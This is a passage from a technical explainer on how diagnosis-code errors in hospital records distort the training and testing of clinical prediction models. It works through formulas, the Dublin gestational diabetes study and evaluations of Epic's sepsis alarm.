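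Random testing is the most direct remedy. In the two-group example, 750 people in group B are untested, and 32 of them are ill. If the hospital tests 150 of the 750 at random, it will find about six cases, which scales up to 30 among all the untested. Adding the 48 known cases gives a prevalence of 7.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 11 percent. A hospital could test people at random with a blood test, but not with catheterisation, which can cause a stroke. Jeong and colleagues found that using blood results for a random tenth of the training participants, still more than 10,000 people, produced models at least as good as statistically correcting the diagnosis codes did.

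When random testing is impossible, a developer can calculate bounds. Without any assumption about the untested, the prevalence in group B could be from 4.8 percent, if none of the 750 is ill, to 79.8 percent, if all of them are. If the developer assumes that the untested are no sicker on average than the tested, the upper limit falls to 19.2 percent. The same assumption gives a range of 7.2 to 14.4 percent for group A. These ranges overlap, so the developer can't tell from the records which group has more disease. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for judging whether an algorithm would improve on human decisions. To get a single answer instead of a range, it has to assume that the recorded data account for whom the decision-makers selected, and that people of every kind had some chance of selection.

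Other recent work uses a model or expert judgment in place of the missing outcomes. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) models unequal testing and diagnosis of kidney disease without using measurements of kidney function, so its correction depends on the model being right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. For the other patients, it uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. These judgments may be the only labels available, but nobody can check whether they are right.

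## Working out what label errors do to a trained model

A hospital can rarely test everyone, so most developers train on labels they know contain errors. They can predict some of the damage to the model with a short calculation.

### From the true risk to the learned risk

Take a large set of patients who look identical in the data, with the same age, blood pressure and so on. A model can't tell them apart, so if it fits the data well, it gives each of them a risk equal to the share of the set that has the diagnosis code. Let p be the share who truly have the disease. If coders miss a share a of the true cases and wrongly code a share b of the non-cases, then

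learned risk = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b = (1 − a − b) × p + b

The term p × (1 − a) represents the true cases that have the code, and (1 − p) × b represents the non-cases that have it by mistake. Since a is one minus the sensitivity and b is one minus the specificity, the formula is the earlier equation for the share of patients with a code, applied to one kind of patient instead of a whole hospital. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in the same form, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves it for a family of training objectives.

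The calculation assumes *class-conditional noise*, in which the chance of an error depends only on the true label, so that a and b are the same for every patient. With a at 20 percent and b at 2 percent, the model learns these risks:

| True risk | Learned risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

Missed cases lower the learned risk for high-risk patients, and false codes raise it for very low-risk patients. The two effects cancel at a true risk of b / (a + b), which is 9.1 percent here. The learned risk never exceeds 80 percent, even for patients who are obviously ill.

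### Why rankings survive and cut-offs do not

The formula describes a straight line that slopes upwards as long as a and b add up to less than 1, so a patient with a higher true risk always has a higher learned risk. If a hospital gives 300 programme places to the patients with the highest scores, it will choose the same people as it would have with perfect labels, provided it has enough data. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that the model that best ranks recorded cases above recorded non-cases also best ranks true cases above true non-cases.

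The result is different when the hospital acts on the probability itself. Suppose a guideline recommends a scan for anyone whose risk is above 50 percent. The equivalent cut-off on the model's scale is 41 percent. If the hospital applies the 50 percent cut-off to the model's output, it will scan only patients whose true risk is above 61.5 percent.

When a and b are equal, a cut-off of 50 percent stays where it is, but all other cut-offs move. With both at 10 percent, for example, a true risk of 10 percent becomes a learned risk of 18 percent. A developer who checks only how often the model picks the more likely label may see no harm from the noise. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) warns that accuracy alone can make a model seem robust when its probabilities are unreliable.

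Yang and colleagues use the shift at 50 percent as a test. They ask an expert for patients whose true risk is known to be about one half, and check what risk a model trained on the recorded labels gives them. The model's estimate should be (1 − a + b) / 2. If it is 41 percent, a exceeds b by 18 percentage points. The developer then knows that coders miss cases more often than they invent them, but doesn't know either rate separately.

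van Os, Kanning and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, saw the same pattern in the records of 89,491 Dutch patients. They predicted the first heart attack, stroke or TIA, and counted an event if a family doctor had either entered a diagnosis code or started the patient on a drug against blood clots. By this definition, 7.5 percent of patients in the training data had an event. When the researchers counted only diagnosis codes, the figure was 3.4 percent. They tested both models against the broader definition. The two ranked patients about equally well, with scores of 0.67 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but the model trained on diagnosis codes systematically underestimated risk. If the codes had missed events evenly across patients, it would have turned a 10 percent risk into about 4.5 percent.

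The broader definition is imperfect too. The drugs included aspirin, which Dutch doctors also prescribed for pain and stable angina, so some of the "missed" events probably never happened. Switching from one definition to the other changes every predicted risk but barely changes the results of a ranking test.

### When coders miss more cases in one group

All of this depends on a and b being the same for everyone. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size have the same true risk of 10 percent and the same b of 2 percent, but that coders miss 10 percent of cases in one group and 40 percent in the other. The learned risks are

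well-recorded group: (1 − 0.10 − 0.02) × 0.10 + 0.02 = 10.8 percent

poorly recorded group: (1 − 0.40 − 0.02) × 0.10 + 0.02 = 7.8 percent

A programme that admits everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10 percent will take everyone in the well-recorded group and nobody in the poorly recorded group. Members of the poorly recorded group need a true risk of 13.8 percent to get in, compared with 9.1 percent for members of the well-recorded group. People are still ranked correctly within each group, but the combined ranking is wrong.

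Counting the wrong labels doesn't reveal this problem. If coders had missed 25 percent of cases in both groups, the data would have contained just as many errors, but the model would have learned the same risk, 9.3 percent, for everyone. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that the harm depends on how the errors are distributed across cases as well as how many there are.

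The developer might leave group membership out of the inputs. If nothing else in the data distinguished the groups, the model would again give everyone 9.3 percent, which treats them equally but leaves them all below the cut-off. In practice, a patient's clinic or address often reveals the group.

Noise whose rate varies with the features of the case is called *instance-dependent*. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the formula still holds for each patient if the developer uses that patient's own values of a and b. They also show that the ranking is preserved when, roughly, errors are most common among patients whose true risk is near 50 percent and become rarer towards either extreme. This pattern is plausible when errors come from the difficulty of the cases, since reviewers disagree most about borderline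 ones. It doesn't fit the two groups above, whose members are equally ill and differ only in how well their illness was recorded.

Jeong and colleagues studied UK Biobank participants, whose blood was tested regardless of medical need. They looked at people with no record of diabetes whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range. Among the non-white participants in this group, a model trained on recorded diagnoses selected 32 percent for testing, while a model trained on blood results selected 89 percent. The two models selected nearly the same share of the white participants.

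Part of that gap may not be due to the labels. The blood measure can run higher in South Asian and Black people with the same actual sugar levels, so some of the people counted as additional cases may not have diabetes. The model trained on blood results also used only participants without a diagnosis, so the models learned from different people. When the researchers used the same participants and added abnormal blood results to the recorded diagnoses, the model trained on diagnoses alone still found 8 to 20 percent fewer cases, depending on the condition.

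### Why more data helps with only some errors

Random errors mean that a model needs more data to reach the same performance, which *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes as a loss of sample efficiency. In the first example, a difference of 10 percentage points in true risk appears as only 7.8 points in the recorded labels. To measure the smaller difference equally well, a developer needs roughly 1 / 0.78², or 1.6, times as many patients. If coders miss 60 percent of cases instead of 20 percent, the developer needs about seven times as many. This may not be a problem for a developer with millions of insurance claims.

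More data helps here because chance errors average out. In a small sample, the share of missed cases among smokers may by chance be well above or below the share among everyone else, but in a large sample the two shares will be close.

In the poorly recorded group, however, the missing cases don't average out. Suppose a developer has 200 patients from this group and finds the code in about 7.8 percent of them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 11.5 percent, which includes the true risk of 10 percent. With 100,000 patients, the interval narrows to between 7.6 and 8.0 percent, which excludes the true risk.

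More data doesn't correct the probabilities under class-conditional noise either, since 50 percent still becomes 41 percent. But a developer who knows a and b can reverse the formula, and some of the correction methods discussed later are based on this. With two groups, the developer needs a separate value of a for each, and can't get those values just by collecting more uncorrected labels.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

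So far, the model has given the same risk to patients who look the same. A large neural network is flexible enough to *memorise* its training data instead, fitting the label of each case even where there is no pattern to learn.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that neural networks can fit random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained several standard networks on it. The networks fitted at least 99 percent of the random labels, and some fitted all of them. They classified about 10 percent of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing. One of these networks, when trained on the true labels with the same settings, also fitted its training data perfectly but classified 86 percent of new photographs correctly. On ImageNet,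 a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95 percent of about a million random labels.

A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. These networks also puzzled theorists because they could fit any labels, yet still did well on new data when trained on true ones. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, classical theory predicted a small gap between training and test performance only for a model too simple to fit random labels.

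Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, and their errors on new photographs increased steadily with the share of random labels. The share of labels randomised in such experiments is higher than the share that end up wrong, because a random label is sometimes the correct one. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that randomising 20 percent of the labels in a ten-class dataset changes only 18 percent of them. With two classes, as in most medical problems, it would change 10 percent.

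Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks also memorise when the data contain patterns to learn. They trained a network 100 times from different random starting points, stopping each time after one pass through the data. With real images, the network got many examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With pure noise in place of images, its success rate varied between examples no more than chance would explain. The researchers concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise the exceptions later. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, could hinder memorisation without harming performance on real data.

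This order is useful when the errors are scattered, because a developer may be able to stop training before the network memorises them. It is probably much less useful when coders miss 40 percent of cases in one group. The missing codes then form a simple pattern shared by many examples, so a network should learn it early, along with the genuine patterns.

Later experiments on arithmetic show that networks don't always learn patterns before they memorise errors, and that memorising errors doesn't always spoil what they have learned. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. The models first learned to add, and at that stage they gave the correct answer even to the mislabelled sums (5485 in this example). They later memorised nearly all the wrong answers but still got nearly all new sums right. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization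 Coexistence* (2026), the models quickly fitted the whole training set, wrong labels faster than correct ones, and improved on new problems only much later.

We shouldn't expect the same from medical records. The numbers in a sum determine its answer, so a network can learn the rule and memorise the exceptions. For a patient with a true risk of 50 percent, the data contain no rule that determines the label. A network that memorises that patient's label will predict a risk near 0 or 100 percent, and the formula for the learned risk will no longer describe its predictions for the patients it was trained on. The formula works best for simple models and for flexible models whose developers have kept them from memorising labels.

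### Errors in the inputs

Diagnosis codes also serve as model inputs, where errors have a different effect. In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) used records of 6,794 Americans aged 55 and over, half of whom had a dementia diagnosis. They grouped each person's other diagnoses into broad categories and trained three kinds of model to predict dementia from them. They then flipped between 5 and 30 percent of the input entries and left the dementia labels unchanged.

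Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but the models' weights for individual risk factors changed more. In the logistic regression, with 5 percent of entries flipped at random, the weight of the strongest risk factor fell from 0.98 to 0.37. The weight of the fifth-ranked factor fell only from 0.75 to 0.64, which moved it to first place. The weight for tuberculosis fell from 0.83 to 0.05. A researcher studying which conditions precede dementia would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two versions of the data.

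But flipping 5 percent of the entries has a large effect on a rare condition. If 0.5 percent of people have had tuberculosis, it leaves about one true case for every ten false ones, which helps explain why the weight nearly vanished. Real codes rarely have so many false positives. In the Alberta hospitals, specificity was at least 97.5 percent for every condition, while random flipping reduces it to 95 percent. The comparison also used the ten factors with the largest weights in the original data, and some of those weights were probably large by luck and would have shrunk in any new sample.

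Noisy inputs do less harm to predictions than to explanations. If the dementia labels are correct, a model can still learn how often people with a recorded tuberculosis code develop dementia, including those who have the code by mistake. Its probabilities will be right on average as long as coders keep making the same errors. But wrong labels distort the probabilities even if every input is correct.

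### What label errors mean for one patient

A model can do well on average and still leave a doctor unable to tell which of its predictions are wrong. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lottery of mistakes" and measures it with a quantity called *regret*. A prediction is regretful if comparing it with the recorded label gives the wrong answer about whether it is correct. Suppose a man had a stroke that nobody coded. Either prediction the model makes about him is regretful, because predicting no stroke is wrong but matches the record, while predicting a stroke is right but looks like an error.

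The researchers used five clinical datasets with between 3,456 and 62,916 records. Two covered patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood, two covered intensive care patients more generally, and one covered people with lung cancer. The models predicted whether patients would survive. The researchers treated the original labels as true and changed 5, 20 or 40 percent of the positive ones to negative. They then trained some models on the altered labels without correction and others with a correction based on the known error rates.

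These are the results for logistic regression on one of the intensive care datasets:

| Positive labels changed | Correction | Predictions that are wrong | Regretful predictions | Wrong predictions that look right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 19.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | Yes | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 40% | No | 33.2% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| 40% | Yes | 19.4% | 19.5% | 5.8% |

With 40 percent of the positive labels changed, the corrected model made hardly more mistakes on average than a model trained on nearly clean data. But the correction didn't reduce regret at all, and for almost one patient in five, comparing the prediction with the recorded label gave the wrong conclusion about whether the prediction was correct.

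Regret stayed the same because it doesn't depend on what the model predicts. When a model predicts yes or no, comparing the prediction with the recorded label misleads exactly when the label is wrong. Regret therefore equals the share of wrong labels, and no training method could have reduced it. The last column is more informative because it counts the mistakes that a doctor checking the model against the records would accept as correct. The correction helped by reducing these from 17.3 to 5.8 percent, but they were still about ten times as common as with 5 percent noise.

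Nagaraj and colleagues also report how many patients could have a wrong label. Because they changed only positive labels, any patient with a negative label might be a true case. These patients made up more than half of every dataset, even at the lowest noise level. This figure makes a small risk look large because it counts everyone whose label has any chance of being wrong. About half of the patients in these datasets were true cases, so a negative label had about a 5 percent chance of being wrong when 5 percent of positive labels were changed, and a 29 percent chance when 40 percent were changed.

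The researchers suggest estimating which patients are most exposed. Their method uses the known error rates to draw many plausible sets of true labels, trains a model on each set, and counts how often each patient's prediction disagrees with the label drawn. A hospital could then withhold the least certain predictions and leave those patients to a doctor. But the method depends on accurate error rates. If the hospital assumed that coders missed 25 percent of cases in every group, when they actually missed 10 percent in one and 40 percent in another, it would underestimate the uncertainty for the second group.

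## Testing a model when the test labels are also wrong

Developers usually test a model on patients they held out of training, comparing its predictions with those patients' recorded labels. The test labels come from the same records as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. A model can therefore look better or worse in testing than it is. The flawed cost algorithm, for example, did well in tests of how accurately it predicted cost.

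Two common measures are *precision*, the share of flagged patients who are cases, and *recall*, the share of cases that the model flags. They are the same as positive predictive value and sensitivity, but applied to a model instead of a code.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the code has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Suppose a hospital uses this code to test a model that never makes a mistake.

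| | Coded | Not coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The model flags exactly the 100 true cases, but only 80 of them have the code, so its apparent precision is 80 percent. It flags 80 of the 98 coded patients, so its apparent recall is 82 percent. These figures are the code's sensitivity and positive predictive value, respectively.

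A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the ranking score used earlier: how often a model scores a case above a non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If the label errors are random among the cases and among the non-cases, then

apparent AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The code's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of coded patients who are true cases, and its negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of uncoded patients who are true non-cases. Here they are 82 and 98 percent, so a perfect model has an apparent AUC of 0.90, the average of the two. Random errors pull every model's AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so two models tested on the same labels are still ranked correctly. But comparing the 0.90 with an AUC from a hospital with better records would make the model look worse than it is.

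### Models that share the records' mistakes

The formula fails when a model can predict the label errors. In the extreme case, a model that flags exactly the 98 coded patients appears to have 100 percent precision and recall, although 18 of those patients are healthy and it misses 20 others who are ill.

Even a partial overlap can make the worse of two models look better. Suppose the test patients come from two clinics, each with 100 true cases. Coders record every case at the first clinic but only 40 percent at the second, and they enter no false codes. Two models each flag 200 patients.

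| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged at the first clinic | 80 | 95 |
| True cases flagged at the second clinic | 80 | 50 |
| True precision | 80% | 72.5% |
| Flagged patients with the code | 112 | 115 |
| Apparent precision | 56% | 57.5% |

Model B finds 15 fewer true cases but looks slightly better, because it finds more cases at the clinic where coders record them. A model trained on these records will tend to resemble Model B, since it learns to underestimate the risk for patients at the second clinic.

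### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of wrong labels in training with their effect in testing. It used 37,651 pregnancy records from 2018 to 2022 at the Coombe Hospital, a maternity hospital in Dublin, and looked at gestational diabetes. The hospital's midwives record the condition by choosing "diabetes developed during pregnancy" from a drop-down list. The diabetes team keeps its own list of patients, adding each woman when the laboratory confirms the diagnosis with a glucose tolerance test. The study used the team's list as the reference standard.

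| | On the diabetes team's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as diabetes | 3,388 | 771 |
| Not recorded as diabetes | 564 | 32,928 |

The records missed 14.3 percent of the diabetes cases on the list, and 18.5 percent of the recorded cases were not on it. Because diabetes was uncommon, only 3.5 percent of all labels were wrong.

Some of these errors may have been mistakes in the list. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted screening, and new guidance recommended shorter tests instead of the usual two-hour one. That year only 70 percent of recorded cases were on the list, compared with 84 percent in the other years combined. Some of the extra "false positives" may have been women diagnosed with a different test. The researchers left 2020 out when training and testing their models.

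They trained a logistic regression to predict diabetes from 79 inputs available at a woman's first visit, around the twelfth week of pregnancy. They trained one version on the raw records and another only on validated records, those where the midwives' entry and the list agreed.

| Training labels | Test labels | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
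| Validated | Raw | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Average precision summarises a model's precision over all possible cut-offs, and guessing would score about 0.12 here. Errors in the training labels made almost no difference to the model's score, and three other kinds of model gave similar results. Errors in the test labels, however, made the same model's average precision look 12 percent lower.

The small change in AUC suggests that the errors were not random. If they had been, the formula above would give an apparent AUC of about 0.76 instead of 0.814. The model probably gave high scores to many women whom midwives recorded as diabetic but who were not on the list. Either midwives are more likely to record diabetes wrongly in women at high risk of it, or some of these women did have diabetes and the list was incomplete.

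Germaine and colleagues also simulated errors by changing up to 90 percent of the positive labels, the negative labels or both. Errors in the training labels lowered performance gradually, and false positives lowered it more than missed cases did, partly because there were many more negative labels to change. Changing a tenth of the negative labels affects about 9 percent of all records, compared with about 1 percent for a tenth of the positive labels.

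False positives in the test labels steadily lowered the AUC, but average precision first fell and then rose. With 90 percent of the negative labels changed to positive, about nine in ten women are labeled as cases, so almost any woman the model flags will appear to be flagged correctly. A developer whose average precision improves should therefore check whether the share of positive labels has also risen.

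The study covers one hospital, and the researchers tried and failed to get data from others. They also dropped records where the two sources disagreed instead of correcting them. The 564 missed cases therefore never appeared with a positive label in training, and the validated test set left out women whose diagnosis may have been the hardest to establish.

The researchers conclude that errors in a small share of records, for example under 5 percent, had no noticeable effect on training. This may not hold for rarer conditions. If 1 percent of patients have a disease, errors in 3.5 percent of records could outnumber the true cases.

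### A sepsis alarm that used the doctors' orders

The Dublin model used information from months before most diagnoses. A sepsis alarm runs while doctors are examining and treating the patient, so its inputs can include their response to the disease it is supposed to predict.

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, sells such an alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

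University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that, for its sepsis model, Epic counted patients billed for sepsis as cases and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and the German study described earlier found that sepsis codes missed most cases. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised are also labelled as non-cases, so the test counts a correct warning about one of them as a false alarm.

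In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model against a definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

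The different labels may not explain the whole gap, because a model often does worse at a new hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

Even a definition based on clinical criteria can give the model credit for a late warning. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at one o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At two o'clock the model, which uses antibiotics as an input, raises the patient's risk score and triggers an alert. At three o'clock, lab results show that the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. The evaluation counts the alert as an hour's warning, although the doctor had acted an hour before it. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

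In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan for signs that clinicians suspected sepsis before the patient met the criteria for it. They recorded when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can indicate that tissues are short of oxygen. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. They then tested the sepsis prediction model three times, each time counting only the predictions made before a different point in the stay.

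| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians began to act, the model did no better than guessing. Leakage is one possible reason, and another is that earlier predictions are harder and have less data behind them. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so leakage may explain only the smaller part of Epic's model's decline.

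The method may also have put the model at a disadvantage. The researchers used each patient's highest score up to the chosen point. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while half of the patients without sepsis stayed for more than 86 hours, giving them much longer to reach a high score. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5. Even so, the study gives no evidence that the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it.

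Epic responded that other organisations had found benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

### The second version and its labels

Epic released a new version in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The new version also uses a different type of model, which a hospital can retrain on its own patients.

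*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians' first relevant order. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so the new one is better, but by less than a comparison with the earlier Michigan results would suggest.

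Treatment still helps determine the label. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria in this study, a patient counted as a case only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes untreated sepsis. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of them to order the cultures and antibiotics required for the label. If a patient's organs were failing for another reason, a false alarm could then count as correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals adopted the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, so this comparison can't show what the labels would have been without alerts.

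*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model's scores with three sets of labels for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Clinicians there did not see the scores.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
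| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model's average precision was highest for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it, and Dutta and colleagues say it performed best there. But Sepsis-3 also has the most cases, which makes high average precision easier to reach. Average precision was about 8 times what random guessing would achieve for Sepsis-3, compared with about 13 times for SEP-1.

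The researchers also repeated the test from Kamran and colleagues' study and found no significant decline. Their result for only the predictions made before the first lactate order is less clear. The AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while average precision rose to 0.38. The rise suggests that this analysis included a larger share of sepsis cases, in which case the two AUCs come from different groups of patients.

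The choice of which predictions to count can matter as much as the definition of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays without retraining it on local patients. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per patient, but 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. In the hourly test, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. This test is closer to clinicians' experience because they respond to individual alerts.

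Other studies of the alarm have measured deaths, which don't depend on who ordered antibiotics. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) found that 1.21 percent of inpatients died after one health system turned on the alerts, a third fewer than the expected 1.82 percent. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so to account for the whole drop, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Other changes at the hospital, or healthier patients, probably explain part of the difference.

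An earlier before-and-after study found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis, but Dutta and colleagues point out that it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among coded patients will fall even if no additional patient survives.

### Checking the test labels first

The Dublin results suggest that a developer who can have only a few hundred charts reviewed should start with the test set. The developer should sample patients by both the model's prediction and the code, and the reviewers should see neither. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 test patients, and 600 of those flagged have the code, as do 380 of those not flagged.

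| Group | Patients | Charts read | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and coded | 600 | 100 | 95 | 570 |
| Flagged, not coded | 400 | 100 | 30 | 120 |
| Coded, not flagged | 380 | 100 | 60 | 228 |
| Neither | 8,620 | 400 | 4 | 86 |

Precision is 60 percent and recall is 61 percent when measured against the codes, but both are about 69 percent when measured against the charts. The recall estimate is less certain because it depends on the four cases in the last group. Allowing for chance in that group alone, recall could be anywhere from 61 to 73 percent. When treatment helps determine the label, this group also contains the patients whose illness nobody noticed, so it should get the largest share of the chart review.

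The developer should then report the results separately for each group of patients. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Sepsis was very rare among these patients, so much of the overall AUC comes from the easy task of distinguishing them from sicker ones. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

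Comparing a model's performance across groups also requires checked labels. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model worked disproportionately badly for any racial group, but their labels counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, those cases will be missing from the comparison.

If nobody can review the charts, a developer may be able to correct the results with error rates from a similar hospital. The Rogan-Gladen formula for prevalence also works for precision when applied only to the flagged patients. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, an apparent precision of 60 percent becomes 74 percent. This is higher than the 69 percent from the charts because the formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the coders', and here they overlap. For the model that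 flags exactly the coded patients, the formula gives an impossible 126 percent, so the developer can tell that the assumption is wrong.

A developer who doesn't trust the assumption can calculate bounds instead. If 10 percent of the 10,000 patients are ill, these error rates imply 200 missed cases and 180 false codes. In the worst case, the model flagged all 180 patients with false codes and none of the missed cases, so its precision is 42 percent. In the best case, it flagged all 200 missed cases and none of the patients with false codes, so its precision is 80 percent. These bounds are enough for a hospital that would accept a precision of 40 percent, but one that needs 60 percent will have to pay for chart reviews.

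## Training with flawed labels and a small set of checked ones

After paying for chart reviews of the test set, a developer may be able to afford only a few hundred more for training, or none. Several methods can still use flawed training labels, and they differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the errors.

### When the error rates are known

Suppose a validation study shows that coders miss a share *a* of the true cases and wrongly code a share *b* of the non-cases. The developer could train a model as usual and then convert its risks by reversing the formula for the learned risk. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) instead build the correction into training by changing the penalty for each patient.

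Let L1 be the penalty for the model's prediction if the patient is a true case, and L0 the penalty if the patient is not. The corrected penalties are

coded patient: [(1 − b) × L1 − a × L0] / (1 − a − b)

uncoded patient: [(1 − a) × L0 − b × L1] / (1 − a − b)

A true case has the code with probability 1 − a and lacks it with probability a, so the average penalty for true cases is 1 − a times the first line plus a times the second. The L0 terms cancel. The L1 terms add up to [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] × L1, or (1 − a − b) × L1, and dividing by 1 − a − b leaves L1. The same steps give L0 for non-cases. Averaged over many patients, the corrected penalty therefore equals the penalty with true labels, even though nobody knows which labels are wrong.

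If a is 20 percent, b is 2 percent, and the model gives a patient a risk of 70 percent, then L1 is 0.36 and L0 is 1.20. The corrected penalty is 0.14 if the patient has the code and 1.23 if not. For a true case, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.23 = 0.36, the same as L1.

The correction increases variance. For any patient, the two possible corrected penalties differ by the gap between L1 and L0, divided by 1 − a − b. In this example, the division makes the gap 1.3 times as large. If a and b added up to 0.9, it would be ten times as large. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so the developer would then need roughly a hundred times as many patients to average it out. If a and b added up to 1, the formula would fail for the same reason as the prevalence correction. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − a − b).

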